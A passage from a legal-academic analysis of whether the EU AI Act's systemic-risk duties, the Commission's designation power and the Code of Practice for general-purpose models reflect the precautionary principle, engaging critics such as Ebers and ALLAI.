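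### What legal writers make of the rules

Some writers assume that AI regulation is precautionary. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, traces current AI rules to risk-management frameworks that grew out of the principle. It argues that these frameworks suit older "big data" systems better than large language models, and recommends case-by-case rules for particular applications. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* is more sympathetic. It describes the Act's scale of risk as trying to reconcile the principle with proportionality, so that low-risk AI is not unduly burdened. Both papers assess AI regulation in general, not the specific duties for general-purpose models. The Act's ban on social scoring, for example, could be precautionary even if those duties were not.

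Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital law has moved away from precaution. In the older model, as they describe it, public authorities rely on scientists to evaluate a physical hazard, such as an air pollutant measured in micrograms per cubic metre, and then restrict it. In digital law, companies assess their own risks, harms such as algorithmic bias have no agreed unit, and the usual remedy is an adjustment rather than a ban. Fundamental rights and democracy replace scientific data as the standard. They still see elements of precaution in two parts of the AI Act, the banned practices and the technical threshold for models with systemic risk, but their footnote on the threshold cites an article number from a draft rather than the adopted Article 51.

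This account is right about who assesses the risk, but it fits general-purpose models only in part. Fundamental rights are not one of the Code's four compulsory risks and have almost no place within them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether "systemic risk" should centre on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, and the four risks are the resulting compromise. Signatories also measure hacking ability on simulated networks and allow for statistical error, which is closer to counting micrograms than to balancing rights. For these four risks at least, EU digital law has moved back towards questions that scientists can test.

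Gstrein and colleagues accurately describe the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but proactive governance can be either precautionary or preventive. For example, an airline that replaces parts before they wear out is acting early on a well-understood risk, which is prevention.

### Ebers's critique

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports regulating AI according to risk but argues that important parts of the Act do not. He discloses that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported the longer version of his paper. His arguments therefore need careful checking, but some of them are well supported.

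Ebers considers the duties in Article 55 inconsistent with genuine risk-based regulation. He argues that it is hard or even impossible to specify which of a general-purpose model's risks are systemic, because the model has no fixed use. He adds that systemic risks cannot be quantified like other risks, because they concern effects on the market or society rather than the probability of a particular harm.

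He is partly mistaken about the law, because the Act's definition of risk includes probability and covers systemic risks too. But he is right that nobody can reliably calculate the probability of most systemic risks, and precaution exists to deal with that kind of uncertainty. His objection therefore counts against calling the duties risk-based but makes it more plausible to call them precautionary.

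His complaints about evidence and benefits are more damaging, because the EU precautionary principle requires a scientific evaluation and a comparison of advantages and drawbacks. A law adopted without either would not be proper precaution, even if it had other merits.

Ebers's criticism of the evidence draws on *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, in which Grozdanovski and De Cooman examined the Commission's original 2021 proposal. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, which included closed questions with suggested answers, and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers adds that the Council and the Parliament later proposed new bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. This criticism does not directly apply to the systemic-risk duties, because the proposal predates ChatGPT and the legislators added those duties during the negotiations.

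For general-purpose models, Ebers concentrates on the compute threshold. He objects that compute is a poor measure of risk and reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. The lobbying does not make the threshold wrong, but it does suggest that the figure of 10^25 did not come from a scientific evaluation. Recital 110, which lists the dangers, refers to what "international approaches" have identified and not to any assessment comparable to EFSA's work on bees.

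This gap matters less than it would for a ban. In Pfizer, the EU institutions had to evaluate the antibiotic before they took it off the market. Article 55 doesn't ban any model, and its first requirement is an evaluation. It would make little sense to require legislators to complete an evaluation before they could order companies to carry one out.

Ebers's complaint about benefits is stronger. He contrasts the Act with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which a manufacturer can justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. An accurate diagnostic program might therefore be acceptable even though nobody can fully explain its results. Article 55 contains no such comparison, so if a filter against bioweapons also stops hospital researchers from getting answers about viruses, the provider is not required to count that loss.

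Other rules fill part of the gap. Recital (f) of the Code encourages targeted safeguards, for example ones that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Under the general principle of proportionality, the Commission must also consider the disadvantages of any restriction it imposes. The Commission must therefore weigh a model's benefits when it considers a recall, but the provider has no express duty to weigh them in its own assessment.

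Ebers thinks the Commission can correct many of these faults without new legislation. It could supplement or replace the compute threshold with benchmarks based on real-world evidence, and help develop a common method for assessing systemic risks. He also wanted the Code to address only relevant risks and stay close to the Act. The threshold has not changed, but the Code has since supplied much of the method. Meta would deny that the Code stayed close to the Act.

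### The five questions applied

The table gives short answers for each of the three objects.

| Question | Duties in Article 55 | Designation | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does uncertainty remain after a scientific evaluation? | Usually, but the provider makes the evaluation | Yes, because the Commission evaluates ability and reach, not harm | Usually, even after tests and risk modelling |
| Is there a minimum of evidence? | The effects must be actual or reasonably foreseeable, unless reach alone is enough | The criteria in Annex XIII | None for the four fixed risks; the provider's analysis for others |
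| Does it permit or require action before proof? | It requires assessment and arguably mitigation | It permits the Commission to impose the duties | It requires mitigation, or no release, if the risk is not acceptable |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The provider must investigate; the Commission must show a breach | The Commission | The provider must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| Is it proportionate and open to review? | It continues after release, with no express weighing of benefits | The provider can request reassessment after six months | Effort depends on the risk, with regular updates |

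The main weakness of Article 55 is that providers evaluate their own models, whereas the court in Pfizer expected independent scientists to do the assessment. The court set that standard for authorities that restrict somebody else's product, partly to protect producers from arbitrary decisions. Under Article 55, independence matters instead because a provider may assess its own model too leniently. Outside evaluators and the AI Office can supply some of that independence.

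The foreseeability condition fits the precautionary reading quite well, although opponents of the precautionary label can also point to it. They can argue that if a provider has to deal only with harms that a competent company could anticipate, the law covers known risks and is therefore preventive. But people can foresee a harm without having established it. Regulators foresaw that resistant bacteria might pass from farm animals to people well before anyone could prove it. The condition does exclude conjecture, but EU precaution excludes it too.

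Whether Article 55 requires providers to take protective measures before there is proof that a harm would occur depends partly on whether "possible" applies to mitigation as well as assessment. Even if it applies only to assessment, assessments will rarely provide that proof, so providers would still often have to act on incomplete evidence.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, so it can act when nobody knows how likely harm is. That is precautionary, but the immediate effect is mild, because the provider must start assessing the model's risks but may keep it on the market in the meantime.

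Carey objects that the classification treats a model as either posing systemic risk or not, and argues that this abandons the idea that obligations should be proportionate to the risk. The objection is fair about entry into the class, but once a model is in the class, the effort can still vary because the Code makes the degree of scrutiny depend on the risk.

The power also has a gap that a consistently precautionary rule would not have. ESM3 is a biology model with beneficial research uses that could also lower the barriers to developing bioweapons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the current rules do not seem to allow ESM3 to be classified as a systemic-risk model, because the Act is ambiguous and the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. This is odd because Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of data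 that count towards designation. The Commission could change its guidelines, but it can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model could remain outside the class even if it were more dangerous than any chatbot.

Signatories to the Code must assess the four fixed risks however thin the evidence is. An assessment is a modest demand, though banning models on the same evidence would be hard to defend. The Code requires much more evidence for the decision on release, and providers must allow for what they do not know.

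The review requirements also resemble precaution. Under the Code, a signatory must reassess its risk-management framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, and sooner if a near miss or a change in its models gives it reason to doubt the framework. It must also consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. These reviews have no end date, so they continue for as long as the science remains unsettled.

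### No licence, and limits the company sets

*GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, lists "limited precautionary measures" among the Code's weaknesses because providers do not need approval for each model before they release it.

The lack of an approval requirement shows only that the EU did not choose the strong version of the precautionary principle, which it does not generally apply. ALLAI's further claim that the Code fails to address risks from internal models goes too far, because signatories recognise that they should also assess and mitigate risks during development. However, the Act's exemption for testing makes it uncertain how far anyone could enforce that.

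ALLAI's other main objection, that providers decide which risks are acceptable, is harder to answer. ALLAI warns of a "dangerous sliding scale". The EU's precautionary principle leaves that decision to public authorities. Under the Code, two companies with the same incomplete evidence can choose different limits, so one may release its model while the other withholds its own. The AI Office can challenge a limit it considers too lenient, but the Code does not guarantee any particular level of protection.

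### A duty to find out

Another interpretation is that the duties mainly make companies produce evidence that nobody else has. By analogy, a law might require a builder whose land may contain unexploded bombs to survey the ground before digging. A stricter law might forbid digging until a survey shows that the ground is clear. If the survey is inconclusive, the first law allows the builder to dig and the second does not. A duty to investigate ends when the investigation has been done properly, whatever it finds, while a duty to abstain lasts until the conditions for acting are met.

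Most of Article 55 resembles the law that requires only a survey, because model evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting produce information. Mitigation and cybersecurity protect people directly. In 2021 the Commission attributed the scarcity of evidence partly to a lack of mechanisms for monitoring AI, and the duties create such mechanisms for the most capable models.

This reading also answers one of Carey's complaints, that the Act gives the appearance of action while leaving open whether systemic risks exist and how far they extend. If the purpose is to find out, the law has to leave those questions open at the start. The complaint still holds if providers investigate badly or keep the results to themselves, and the public will see only summaries of much of what they find.

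Producing evidence can be a form of precaution. Vargas and De Gregorio give the example of the environmental impact assessments the EU requires for certain construction and other projects. The law lists broad factors to examine, such as biodiversity, soil and water, but does not prescribe a result. They regard these assessments as consistent with the logic of precaution because they help people decide under uncertainty. The Commission's guidance of 2000 also says that precautionary measures should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing scientific evidence. The main difference from the AI Act is that an authority considers an environmental assessment before it approves the project, whereas the AI Office may first see a provider's report on the day of release.

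But a duty to investigate can also be justified without precaution. In the earlier invented example, a possible harm of EUR 100 billion had a probability between 0.1% and 5%, and a mitigation costing EUR 200 million would eliminate the risk. Suppose now that the probability is either 0.1% or 5%, with equal likelihood, and that a EUR 5 million study would reveal which.

Without the study, it is worth paying for the mitigation, because the expected loss is EUR 2.55 billion. With the study, there is a 50% chance that the answer is 5% and the mitigation is needed. There is also a 50% chance that the answer is 0.1%, in which case it is cheaper to accept an expected loss of EUR 100 million. The average cost is then:

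5 + (0.5 × 200) + (0.5 × 100) = EUR 155 million

That is EUR 45 million less than paying for the mitigation straight away. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the study, so a law that required only the study would not have to be precautionary. Whether the law is precautionary depends more on what the company must do if the study leaves the question open.

### When the tests leave the question open

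The answer is in Measure 4.2 of the Code, which allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Suppose a provider has completed every required test for biological risk. Its best estimate is that the model multiplies a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by between 1 (no help) and 2. Further tests would take a year and might not narrow the range.

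If the Code contained only a duty to investigate, the provider could publish its results and release the model. But suppose the provider has set a risk tier at a factor of 1.5. The upper part of its range is above that tier, so a proper safety margin would probably require it to treat the tier as reached, even though nobody has shown that the model helps beginners at all. It would then need stronger safeguards, and would have to withhold the model if it could not make the risk acceptable. For signatories, uncertainty can therefore be enough to prevent a release, which the evidence-producing reading cannot explain.

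The same provider could have set its tier at a factor of 3, which would put the whole range below the tier. It could then probably release the model without additional safeguards, but it would still have to explain to the AI Office why it chose 3 and why the remaining risk was acceptable. The Code works more like a duty to investigate and give reasons as the tier becomes more lenient.

Article 55 has no express rule like Measure 4.2. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it had met the article's requirements by assessing the risk properly and adding reasonable safeguards, even though the range was still between 1 and 2. The Commission could reply that mitigating a "possible" risk sometimes means not releasing the model. If that argument failed, it could still use its powers under Article 93 to request mitigation or restrict the model. Those powers are a more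 traditional form of precaution, in which a public authority examines incomplete evidence and decides whether a product may stay on the market.
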